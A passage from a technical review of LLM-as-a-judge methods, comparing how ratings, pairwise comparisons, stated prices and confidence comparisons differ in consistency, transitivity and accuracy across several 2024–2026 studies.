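The formula's second, smaller flaw is that it converts a 100-point score to the five-point scale by multiplying by 4/99, which gives results from 0.04 to 4.04 instead of 1 to 5. The missing 0.96 is the same for every answer, so it can't affect which of two answers scores higher, but it would distort any comparison with a human rating. An evaluator who adopts the method should divide by the total probability and add 0.96.

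### How often ratings and comparisons conflict

Wang and colleagues count a conflict when the lower-rated answer wins the comparison, when the ratings differ but the comparison is a tie, or when the ratings are equal but one answer wins. They took 80 questions from MT-Bench and 500 from ArenaHard, a set of difficult requests from real users, and collected answers from models ranging from Alpaca-13B to GPT-4o. The test of ratings used 10,800 pairs of answers, balanced so that every rating level was equally common. People checked the reference ratings and comparisons.

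The main results cover four judges, all released in 2024. In the table, the baseline rating is the integer the judge writes on a five-point scale. The last two columns give the share of five-answer sets with at least one transitivity violation, before and after tie-breaking.

| Judge | Conflicts, baseline | Conflicts, G-Eval | Conflicts, TrustJudge | Sets with violations, baseline | Sets with violations, TrustJudge |
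|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% | 24.33% | 6.01% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fall from 23.32 to 14.89 percent. Most of this drop comes from using probabilities at all, since the older G-Eval already reaches 15.77 percent. The entries in the paper's breakdown appear to be separate changes to the baseline. If so, the softmax alone lowers the rate to 17.08 percent, slightly more than the 100-point scale alone, which lowers it to 17.94 percent. For GPT-4o, the 100-point scale helps more than the softmax, with a conflict rate of 24.01 percent compared with 25.50 percent.

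Part of the improvement follows from the definition of a conflict. Two mean scores are almost never exactly equal, so the third kind of conflict nearly disappears. The second kind becomes more common, because every tied comparison now conflicts with a small difference in the means. Wang and colleagues therefore let the evaluator set a tolerance and treat scores within it as equal. They recommend a small positive value, although this brings back intransitive ties.

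The benefit also depends on the judge. In a separate test, three smaller models judged 1,200 answers to 120 questions in eight subjects. Averaged over subjects, the conflict rate fell from 31.7 to 26.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 11.6 to 8.2 percent for Gemma-2-9B, but rose slightly for Qwen2.5-7B, from 26.6 to 27.0 percent. The paper's average over all three judges, which fell from 23.3 to 20.6 percent, does not show this difference. In mathematics, the plain integer ratings did slightly better than either method based on probabilities.

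Conflicts were far more common when the judges rated one quality at a time. With separate prompts for factuality, coherence and helpfulness, Llama-3.1-70B's ratings and comparisons conflicted on 52.2 percent of pairs, or 41.5 percent with TrustJudge. These figures come from a different set of questions and answers, so the prompts may not fully explain the difference, but they are a reason not to assume that narrower questions produce more consistent judgments. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, had conflicts on 58.8 percent of pairs, compared with 29.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training damaged its ability to judge, but one model is too little evidence to conclude this about reasoning models in general.

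### Two ways of breaking ties

In the comparisons, the baseline records a tie after a reversal, which produces many intransitive ties. Wang and colleagues classify 84.6 percent of the transitivity violations they found for Llama-3.1-8B as intransitive ties, and 89.9 percent of those for Llama-3.1-70B. The rest are strict cycles and mixed violations, which the paper counts together.

TrustJudge offers two ways to avoid these ties. One adds the judge's probabilities for each verdict across the two orders. Suppose that when X comes first, the probabilities are 0.55 for X, 0.35 for Y and 0.10 for a tie. When Y comes first, they are 0.25 for X, 0.70 for Y and 0.05 for a tie. The most likely verdict changes from X to Y, so the baseline records a tie. The sums are 0.80 for X, 1.05 for Y and 0.15 for a tie, so Y wins. The method only changes results for pairs on which the two orders disagree, because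 a verdict that is most likely in both orders also has the largest sum.

A simple model suggests why this should recover real information. Let *d* be X's lead in latent score and *b* the bonus for the first position, and suppose the judge always names a winner with Bradley–Terry probabilities. X's summed probability is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b))) + 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − b)))

which is above 1 exactly when *d* is positive, whatever the size of *b*. If X leads by 0.7 and the bonus is 1, X wins 85 percent of the time from first place and 43 percent from second. The likeliest verdict flips, but the sum of 1.27 correctly favours X. Adding probabilities therefore removes the threshold that position bias creates, as long as the bonus is the same in both orders of a pair.

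The other method uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. When the two answer orders produce different verdicts, the evaluator takes the one from the order with the lower perplexity. The paper is inconsistent about which text's perplexity is used. The algorithm uses the two answers joined together in each order, while the theoretical argument uses the judge's explanation. For the joined answers, there is no obvious reason why the more predictable order should give the better verdict.

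Even so, both methods reduced violations sharply. In sets of four answers, the share with a violation fell from 7.23 percent to 1.94 percent for Llama-3.1-70B with summed probabilities, and to 2.18 percent with perplexity. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it fell from 14.01 percent to 6.26 percent with summed probabilities and 4.80 percent with perplexity. In sets of five, for which the main results include only summed probabilities, Llama-3.1-70B's share fell from 15.22 to 4.40 percent. Rates for whole sets look worse than rates for triads because each set contains several triads, with ten in a set of five. Llama-3.1-70B's baseline of 7.23 percent for sets of four implies that between 1.8 and 7.2 percent of triads had a violation.

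Any rule that breaks ties would produce a large part of this reduction. Breaking ties eliminates intransitive ties and mixed violations, leaving only strict cycles. Even coin tosses would look effective, because they turn an intransitive tie into a cycle only one time in four. For Llama-3.1-70B, where intransitive ties make up 89.9 percent of violations, coin tosses would remove about two thirds of all violations from these triads alone. The actual method removed 73 percent in sets of four and 71 percent in sets of five. Coin tosses would do somewhat worse than this estimate, because they would also create new cycles in a quarter of the triads where all three pairs tie. The paper has no such control, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from information in the probabilities and how much from the absence of ties.

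Wang and colleagues report that summed probabilities raised the share of verdicts that exactly matched the reference from 80.42 to 81.61 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, from 78.67 to 81.51 percent for GPT-4o and from 75.67 to 81.68 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Breaking ties at random would also raise this share, because a tie counts as wrong whenever the reference names a winner, and a coin toss would get half of those pairs right. Coin tosses would produce the 1.19-point gain for Llama-3.1-70B if only 2.4 percent of pairs were ties of this sort. Breaking ties therefore did not make the judges less accurate, but showing that it recovered the right order would require the number of ties and the accuracy on those pairs.

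Accuracy for ratings is measured by how often one method's score is closer to the reference than another's. On the five-point scale, TrustJudge was closer than the integer rating in 51.8 percent of cases for Llama-3.1-70B, 50.3 percent for GPT-4o and 45.4 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. On the 100-point scale, it was closer in 54.5, 55.6 and 54.7 percent of cases, respectively. The gain in accuracy is much smaller than the gain in consistency. Some of the gain in consistency may come from removing random variation, since the judges ran at a temperature of 1.0 and a single sampled verdict varies more than a result calculated from probabilities.

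### Asking for prices

Prices seem to solve one problem with ratings, which is that nobody knows how much better a 4 is than a 3. A dollar means the same in every question, so a model's prices for two items also imply how much more one is worth than the other. An evaluator can ask the model about that difference directly.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models this way in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. Each prompt described a person's preferences, such as mainly wanting a low fare. In some prompts, the researchers asked for the most this person would pay for an item, such as a flight, without showing a price. In others, they showed two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

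Suppose a model states that someone would pay up to $400 for a five-hour flight and $300 for an eight-hour one. If the listed prices are $360 and $220, the person gains $40 from the first flight and $80 from the second, so the slower flight could become $40 more expensive before the person stopped preferring it. If the model answers $70 when asked directly for this amount, the two estimates differ by $30, about 10 percent of the average listed price.

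The reasoning relies on quasi-linearity, the economists' term for the assumption that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price. Ford and colleagues otherwise let each item have any value, so they do not assume, for example, that each extra hour of travel lowers an item's value by the same amount.

Their global test finds the item values that best reproduce all the average answers, then measures the typical error that remains. Some error would remain in any case because answers vary between calls. To allow for this, they simulate 2,000 sets of answers from a model with exactly the fitted values and the observed amount of variation, and count how often the remaining error is at least as large as the error from the real answers.

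Two local checks locate inconsistencies. The path check compares the direct answer for two offers with the sum of the answers going through a third offer. If B is worth $30 more than A, and C $20 more than B, then C should be worth $50 more than A. The item check compares the direct answer with the difference between the two offers' stated values, as in the flight example. A model can pass the path check and fail the item check if its answers about pairs are consistent with each other but don't match its values for single offers.

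### What six models answered

Ford and colleagues ran the audit on July 27 and 28, 2026. It covered flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three descriptions of preferences for each. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. The first three columns of the table give the typical error left by the best-fitting values, in dollars and as a percentage of the average price. The next two give the share of local checks with a disagreement too large to attribute to chance. About 5 percent of checks would fail by chance alone.

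| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Path check failed | Item check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 39% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 40% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 55% | 88% |
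| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 6% | 42% |

No model's answers fitted a single set of values. Five of the six models failed the global test for all nine combinations of product and preference, and Qwen failed for four. Qwen's lower count doesn't make it the most consistent model, since its error for hotels is the largest in the table. Its answers probably varied more between calls, which makes real disagreements harder to detect. For example, its average error of $67 for one set of apartment questions could be due to chance.

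The item check failed more often than the path check for every model. Asking about one item and asking about two offers seem to measure different things, even in the same currency. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in 6 of 48 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1 of 48 for GPT-5.5, so the choice of method would sometimes change a decision. Five of Claude's six reversals concerned flights and none concerned hotels, although its dollar errors were much larger for hotels. This is probably because the hotel prices were far apart, at $100, $550 or $1,000 a night, so an error of $100 rarely changed which offer was better.

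The audit included only three kinds of hotel room, from half a star to five stars, compared with 19 flights and 21 apartments. With so few values to adjust, the best fit cannot reduce the disagreement as much, so the large hotel errors should not be taken as a finding about hotels.

In a further version of the path check that bears on thresholds, Ford and colleagues divided a change in apartment size or flight time into 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and added up the answers. Between 2 and 16 steps, the average gap between the total and the direct answer grew from 5.7 to 17.1 percent of the price for Claude Opus 4.8, from 5.8 to 11.6 percent for GPT-5.5, and from 8.3 to 36.2 percent for GPT-OSS 120B. A threshold would make the gap grow like this. If a model answers $0 whenever a few extra square feet seem too small to matter, its answers for many small steps add up to almost nothing, even though the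 whole change is worth a good deal. But a model that never answers below $10 would also have a growing gap, in the opposite direction. The published averages don't show the gap's direction, so they fit either explanation, and the test used only four paths.

The audit can reject the claim that one set of dollar values lies behind all the answers, but it can't establish which answers are right, because no people took part. It also can't distinguish a contradiction from a failure of quasi-linearity. Someone with $600 to spend might set a $600 limit for any hotel room and still care a great deal about the difference between two rooms that cost more. That person would fail the item check without being confused. The table also has no human figure for comparison, although people's stated prices are known to depend on how the question is asked. Ford and colleagues recommend repeating the audit on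 the items a system will handle and checking a model's judgments with people where possible.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. An 80 percent chance of $7.50 and a 20 percent chance of $30 are both worth $6 on average, so it is reasonable to choose either one or to price either one higher, but not to choose one and price the other higher. Someone who pays $9 for the riskier gamble, swaps it for the safer one and then sells that for $7 loses $2.

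A 2026 experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for the same pattern. It used 28 pairs of this kind and eight control pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the experimenter asked the model in separate sessions which gamble it preferred and what price it would sell each for. With three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions, this came to 25,920 calls.

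The measure of inconsistency is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices favour different gambles. If a model chooses the safer gamble 90 percent of the time but prices it higher only 30 percent of the time, that chance is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66 percent. Noise alone can produce a high figure, since a model that chose and priced at random would get 50 percent. The experimenter therefore also calculated the smallest disagreement compatible with the choice and pricing percentages, which is the difference between them, or 60 percent in the first case and zero in the second.

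In the main prompt format, the models' choices and prices disagreed in an average of 48.4 percent of cases at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent at the highest. Most of these disagreements were in the direction found in people, with the models choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher. This happened in 38.9 percent of cases at the lowest settings and 25.4 percent at the highest, while the reverse happened in 9.5 and 5.3 percent. The smallest compatible disagreement fell much less than the total, from 34.2 to 27.1 percent, so more than half of the improvement probably came from less random answers. All four models became more consistent with more reasoning, Claude the most and GPT-5.5 the least.

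The control pairs produced few inconsistencies, so the models could evidently compare gambles when one was plainly better. One explanation, from research on people, is that the models focus on the prize when asked for a price, because both are in dollars, but give more weight to the chance of winning when asked to choose. This resembles Tversky's model, in which a second attribute decides close pairs, except that here the deciding attribute changes with the question. But the gambles are also a famous example from psychology, and the models may have learned the pattern from descriptions of it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and the paper is unfinished, according to its author.

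Its rates also don't apply to choices in general, because many of the pairs had nearly equal expected values, where a slight change of emphasis is most likely to reverse an answer. Each question came in a new session, so the results describe the model's answers across many calls. People in the 1971 study contradicted their own earlier answers, but the model might have been consistent within a single session. Asking for the choice and both prices in one conversation would test this, though a model with its earlier choice in context may simply set its prices to match.

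## Asking for pairwise judgments

The way an evaluator asks a pairwise question affects the verdict, even though the question needs no rating scale. The evaluator can show the items in one order or both, allow ties or require a winner, record only the answer or also its probability, and choose whether to ask for an explanation first. With more than two items, the judge can also rank the whole list at once.

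### One order or both

Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and it matters most when the items are close. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare pairs from a set of 200 student essays and from a set of 200 school texts, which the models judged on how easy they are to understand. For the quarter of school-text pairs that people placed furthest apart, GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text in both orders 96 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the closest quarter.

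When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, it chose the first text 97 percent of the time for school texts and 3 percent of the time for essays. Because the direction of the bias depended on the task, an evaluator can't measure the bias on one task and use the result to correct for it on another. If only one call per pair is possible, the best option is to randomise the order so that no item gains systematically from its position, although position may still decide any single close comparison.

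Swapping the order also helps in choosing a prompt when there are no human labels. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested ten paraphrases of the same comparison prompt. The paraphrases whose verdicts more often stayed the same after a swap generally agreed more with people. The test is less useful for choosing between judges. Across Brocai and Becker's 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency after a swap had a correlation of 0.56 with how closely the judge's ranking of the texts matched people's, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.90 for the pairs furthest apart.

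If the judge also reports how strongly it prefers an item, the evaluator can do better than record a tie whenever the two verdicts conflict. In *UPA* (2026), a method for improving prompts, the judge answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is a strong preference for the first response and 3 is a tie. The method subtracts the second order's score from 6 and averages the result with the first order's score. A judge that answers 4 both times, slightly preferring whichever response comes first, gets (4 + 2)/2 = 3, a tie. If it answers 5 and then 4, the average is 3.5, a small lead for the response that came first in the first call.

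### Ties or a forced choice

Recording ties reveals a judge's threshold. Brocai and Becker counted every reversal as a tie and found no strict cycles for any judge on either dataset. Mixed violations made up at most 4.9 percent of triads, while intransitive ties made up between 3.6 and 29.3 percent. Position bias would produce this pattern if it acted as a threshold. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, had the most intransitive ties, yet its ranking of the school texts correlated with the human ranking almost as strongly as GPT-5.4-nano's (0.68 versus 0.69).

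If the evaluator had asked once and accepted the winner, those ties would have disappeared from the data, but position would have decided the close pairs. The harm depends on how close the items are. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60 percent of pairs and differed only in where their errors fell. Judges whose errors were concentrated on distant pairs produced much worse rankings. A judge that uses length only to decide close pairs can therefore rank widely spaced texts well. If the items are all similar, as with successive versions of one model, length could determine most of the ranking.

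A judge may rarely declare a tie even when the prompt allows one. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge rated both answers equally in 59.8 percent of 7,000 pairs, but declared a tie in only 3.9 percent when it compared the same answers directly. Effective accuracy was 60.5 percent with ratings and 80.6 percent with direct comparison, so many of the extra verdicts were informative. But the low tie rate doesn't measure how many of the other verdicts would reverse if the order of the answers were swapped.

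Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two formats. (*TrustJudge* is by a different team.) They tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and two 7-billion-parameter models on MT-Bench and on 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with one preferred answer per pair. A correct winner scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a wrong winner 0. When the models explained their reasoning before giving a verdict, Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 74.2 percent when it had to name a winner, 73.2 percent with a tie option, and 70.0 percent on a five-point scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 88.6 and 88.9 percent across the formats.

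These results slightly favour forced choice, but so does the test, because every pair in it has a clear winner. On the full set of MT-Bench pairs, where human opinion is often divided, GPT-4o's probabilities came closest to the human split with the five-point scale and no explanation. The mean squared error was 0.087, compared with 0.097 for three options and 0.101 for two. The comparison measures accuracy, not transitivity, so it doesn't show which format gives the fewest contradictions.

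The evaluator also needs a rule for pairs left undecided. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) let the judge answer "no preference", because two solutions can be equally right or equally wrong and a forced choice would add noise. When the judge's answers in the two orders conflict, they pick a winner at random because their knockout tournament needs one. This is reasonable for selecting a solution, but anyone who saves only the winners can't tell which ones were picked at random.

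The rule for split votes can change the conclusion of an experiment. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B decide each comparison by a vote of four calls, two in each order, and lowered the temperature from 1 to 0. The estimated effect on accuracy differed by 9.84 percentage points depending on whether they treated a two–two split as no answer or tossed a coin. Since a coin is right half the time, splits must have become about 20 percentage points more common at the lower temperature.

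The example from the previous section, in which X leads by 0.7 and the first position is worth a bonus of 1, shows why a lower temperature can cause this. At a temperature of 1, X wins 85 percent of calls when listed first and 43 percent when listed second, so a four-call vote picks X 53 percent of the time and splits 37 percent of the time. At a temperature of zero, the judge is perfectly repeatable, but the first item always wins, so every vote splits and the votes no longer show that the judge leans towards X.

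### One answer or the probability of each

Token probabilities can recover that lean. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared two ways of combining judgments from the two orders: taking the most likely verdict from each order and combining the verdicts, or averaging the probabilities and then picking a verdict. When the judge had three options and gave an explanation, averaging first raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7 to 73.1 percent. GPT-4o's verdicts reversed less often, and its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

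Fewer ties alone can't explain Llama's gain. A tie scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss on average, so breaking the ties at random would have left the accuracy at 56.7 percent. The same check isn't possible for the TrustJudge tests by Wang and colleagues.

The two methods also differ in transitivity. The table gives results for forced choices on MT-Bench. A triad counts as intransitive if it contains a strict cycle, a mixed violation or an intransitive tie. Accuracy is calculated on pairs where all the human raters agreed.

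| Judge and what is combined | Intransitive triads, with explanation | Intransitive triads, without | Accuracy, with explanation | Accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdicts | 2.6% | 2.2% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o, probabilities | 0.7% | 0.3% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdicts | 23.4% | 21.8% | 76.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, probabilities | 4.0% | 2.3% | 80.0% | 76.5% |

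Breaking ties by coin toss is a useful benchmark here too. It turns a quarter of intransitive ties and half of mixed violations into strict cycles and leaves existing cycles unchanged, so at least a quarter of the violations would remain. For Llama, that is at least 5.9 percent of triads with an explanation and 5.5 percent without. Averaging the probabilities did better, at 4.0 and 2.3 percent. For GPT-4o with an explanation, averaging gave 0.7 percent, which is no better than the lower limit for coin tosses.

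Ratings were even more transitive, though comparisons of single numbers, such as mean ratings, are transitive by definition. A more informative test is to prefer whichever of two answers would probably score higher if the evaluator drew one score for each from the judge's probabilities. This rule can produce cycles, as happens with nontransitive dice, but at most 0.6 percent of triads were intransitive.

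The averaged probability is more useful than the winner it implies, because picking a winner counts an average of 0.51 as much as one of 0.95. For Llama on RewardBench, recording conflicts as ties gave a mean squared error of 0.240. Turning the average into a definite winner raised the error to 0.265, while keeping the average reduced it to 0.222.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In every row of the table, an explanation made the judge more accurate and less transitive. But on RewardBench, with probabilities averaged, GPT-4o was right 90.5 percent of the time without an explanation and 88.6 percent with one.

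Liu and colleagues found a much larger loss of transitivity in 2024. They had ten models, from Llama-2-7B to DeepSeek-V2, compare summaries for coherence, documents for relevance and events for their order in time. The models had to name a winner, and the measure was the share of five-item sets without any cycle. A judge that tossed coins would score 12 percent, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of verdicts fit an ordering. (The paper counts 2 to the power of the number of items, which would give 32, fewer than the 120 orderings.)

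Asking for reasoning lowered this share in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. On summaries, the share fell from 93.1 to 79.4 percent for DeepSeek-V2, even though the model's agreement with people rose from 72.7 to 74.9 percent. For Llama-2-13B, the share fell from 86.6 to 55.8 percent while agreement rose from 58.3 to 66.6 percent. Agreement rose for only three of the ten models on this task.

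Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning changes the judge's standard from one comparison to the next. A judge might stress the ending of a summary in one explanation and its transitions in another, which is how a second attribute produces cycles. Wang, Zhang and Choi describe a different effect, in which writing an explanation commits the judge to a verdict before it reports one. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise verdicts on MT-Bench, with the two options coded as 0 and 1, was 0.114 without an explanation and 0.012 with one. Averaging over the two orders of presentation then helps little, because the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Consistent with both accounts, Feng and colleagues found that thinking before the verdict increased the variation between repeated calls.

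Part of the fall reported in *Aligning with Logic* may come from weaker position bias rather than worse judgment. When the items are in a fixed order, a model that strongly favors one position can appear transitive. Mistral-7B scored 95.1 percent for transitivity on summaries without reasoning, but only 59.9 percent of its verdicts stayed the same when the items were swapped. If reasoning made it rely less on position, its verdicts could become less transitive without becoming worse. The differences in the table above are smaller, and every result there uses both orders, which fits this explanation. Both studies also prompted older models for an explanation, so their figures may not apply to current models trained to reason at length.

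### Asking which item is worse

A judge that says A is better than B should pick B when asked which is worse. Liu and colleagues also tested how often judges do this. A judge that always chose the first option would score zero, and one that answered the reversed question at random would score 50 percent. When judging summaries without reasoning, Llama-3-8B scored 48.9 percent and DeepSeek-V2 scored 84.9 percent.

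The wording of the question may be partly responsible. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment on comparative mathematics problems in which words such as "more" and "less" biased models' answers towards the word used, even though the questions were logically equivalent. The reversed question is therefore a useful check on a sample of pairs, but averaging its answers into the main result could add a new bias.

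Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the inconsistencies through training. They started with 14,800 human comparisons of summaries and flipped 10 percent of the labels to imitate noise. Their method, REPAIR, scores each summary by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons, so three wins and one loss give 0.5. It then ranks the summaries by score and generates a new, consistent set of comparisons from the ranking. They trained Llama-3-8B on each version of the data and tested it on 200 examples.

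| Training data | Agreement with people | Five-item sets without a cycle | Same verdict after swap | Consistent when asked which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, plus reversed questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the improvement in transitivity and swap consistency came from ordinary training on the noisy comparisons. The repaired set was also about twice as large, so its size may explain some of the additional gain. Only training on reversed questions improved the judge's answers to them. The repair made the judge more consistent but did not increase its agreement with people.

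### Pairs or a whole list

Ranking a list in one call takes much less compute than comparing every pair, and it was about as accurate in one test. Wang, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o to rank six answers to each MT-Bench question. Its order matched the human verdict on 86.8 percent of pairs, compared with 85.6 to 87.3 percent for forced pairwise choices. When GPT-4o had to write out all the pairwise verdicts before the list, accuracy fell to 83.7 percent.

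A ranked list is always transitive, so it can't reveal a threshold. The judge has to put one item above another even if it sees no difference. An answer's place in the prompt also affects its rank. Of the list formats tested, the direct list had the strongest correlation between the two, though it was at most 0.12.

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, showed that parts of a model's ranking can be arbitrary. They had five models rank the four options of 1,140 multiple-choice questions, once from best to worst and once from worst to best. GPT-4o's two rankings agreed on the best option 85.4 percent of the time, but on the complete order only 44.6 percent of the time. Each question has one right answer, so there is often little reason to rank one wrong option above another.

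They also removed one option and checked whether the other three stayed in the same order. For GPT-4o, the two orders were about 80 percent similar when they removed a wrong option and 66 percent similar when they removed the right one. For Llama-3-70B, the figures were about 66 and 50 percent. Removing an option that should be irrelevant can therefore change the order of the others, especially when only wrong answers remain.

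The size of the effect is uncertain. The similarity score is one minus the edit distance between the orders divided by twice the number of options. If moving an option counts as one deletion and one insertion, two random orders of three options would average 67 percent, so several of the published scores are no better than chance and Llama's 50 percent is well below it. A scoring fault could explain this, such as the letters of the remaining options shifting after one was removed. Such a fault should affect right and wrong options about equally, so the contrast between them is more credible than the scores. Pairwise prompts avoid the problem because the judge never sees the third option.

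### A procedure for one comparison

For a judge that provides token probabilities, this evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Ask which item is better in two separate calls, one for each order, without a tie option.
2. Average each item's probability of winning over the two calls.
3. Save the average and note whether the likeliest verdict reversed. If the result can be a tie, decide in advance how close to 0.5 the average must be.

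If the service withholds probabilities, the evaluator can make at least two calls in each order at a temperature above zero and use the share of wins instead. Asking for an explanation affects accuracy differently depending on the judge and the task, so it is best to test this on a sample with known answers. The same sample can show whether extra calls help. On 120 new items, Feng and colleagues used trial calls to choose between a single call and a vote, and the chosen method was 5.89 points more accurate than the other, averaged over five settings.

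The basic procedure takes two calls per pair, or four without probabilities. Comparing every pair among seven items takes 42 calls, while rating each item takes seven and ranking the list in both orders takes two. A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, but judging each criterion separately multiplies the number of calls. With eight candidates and five criteria, Guan and Du's method takes 70 calls, while judging each candidate on its own takes 40.

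## Asking for confidence, and acting on a cut-off

As with judgments of quality, an evaluator can ask a model for a number expressing its confidence in each answer, or show it two of its answers and ask which one it is more confident about. A number is more convenient because a rule such as "answer only above 0.85" requires one. But models tend to give the same few high numbers for most of their answers, which hides differences in confidence much as a coarse rating scale hides differences in quality.

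### Comparing confidence in two answers

In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) tested the second approach on five models released in 2023 and 2024. They used 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice tests, on subjects including graduate-level science, medicine, law and common sense.

The model first answers every question. The procedure then pairs each question with 15 others drawn at random and shows the model both questions with its answers. The model must choose the one it is more confident it answered correctly, and ties are not allowed. A test of 250 questions needs 3,750 comparisons, about 12 percent of all possible pairs. The procedure does not deliberately repeat pairs in reverse order. If it always shows the current question first, as the published algorithm appears to do, each question comes first 15 times and second about 15 times,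 so position bias adds noise but does not systematically favour any question.

Three standard methods turn the wins into scores. Elo, the chess rating system, starts every question at 1,000 points and adjusts both scores after each comparison, with larger changes for more surprising results. The Bradley–Terry model fits all the comparisons at once. TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, also tracks how uncertain each score is. The choice of method made little difference.

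The last step rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled scores are not probabilities, because even if a model answered all 250 questions correctly, its lowest-scoring answer would still get 0. An evaluator can't interpret a cut-off of 0.85 on this scale without first checking, on questions with known answers, how often the model is right at each score.

Shrivastava and colleagues mention that the comparisons were occasionally circular. They don't report how often, although random pairing should have produced several thousand complete triads per test. All three methods put the questions on a single scale regardless, so the final scores don't show the circularity.

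### How much the comparisons helped

The study's main measure is selective accuracy. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, calculates the accuracy of the top answer, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages the results. If two of four answers are right and both come first, the accuracies are 100, 100, 67 and 50 percent, which average 79 percent. If the two wrong answers come first, the average is 21 percent.

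The table compares three methods: one stated number, 15 sampled answers combined with their stated numbers, and the best of the three scoring methods for comparisons. The last three columns give the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Model | Selective accuracy, one number | 15 numbers | Comparisons | Right above wrong, one number | 15 numbers | Comparisons |
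|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 57.5% | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 64.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7% | 81.1% | 81.9% | 62.7% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.4% | 87.2% | 69.8% | 77.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 68.5% | 72.6% | 71.3% |

For every model, comparisons give higher selective accuracy than a single stated confidence number, by 1.1 to 6.1 points. Both methods grade answers from the same prompt, so the gain comes from better confidence estimates rather than better answers.

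The advantage over repeated numbers is less certain. It was 4.9 points for Llama but between −0.1 and 1.8 points for the other four models, and choosing the best of three scoring methods after seeing the results makes the comparisons look slightly better than they are. For GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude, repeated numbers were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The two measures may disagree because combining 15 samples can change the answers themselves, and selective accuracy depends on how many answers are right.

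The results also depended on the subject. For Llama, comparisons raised selective accuracy in college chemistry from 58.5 to 75.1 percent. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, selective accuracy was at most 87.0 percent with comparisons but 92.0 percent with repeated numbers.

In further tests on GPT-4o, when the model saw only the two questions and had to say which was harder, selective accuracy fell from 87.2 to 81.9 percent, below the 84.0 percent from asking for a single confidence number. Asking the model to explain its choice lowered accuracy slightly, to 86.8 percent, and sometimes led it to invent evidence for both answers. Going from 5 to 10 comparisons per question doubled their lead over the same number of repeated answers, from 0.9 to 1.8 points, but going to 15 added nothing. With Llama, the lead was still growing, from 3.2 points at 10 comparisons to 4.9 at 15.

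### Two later tests

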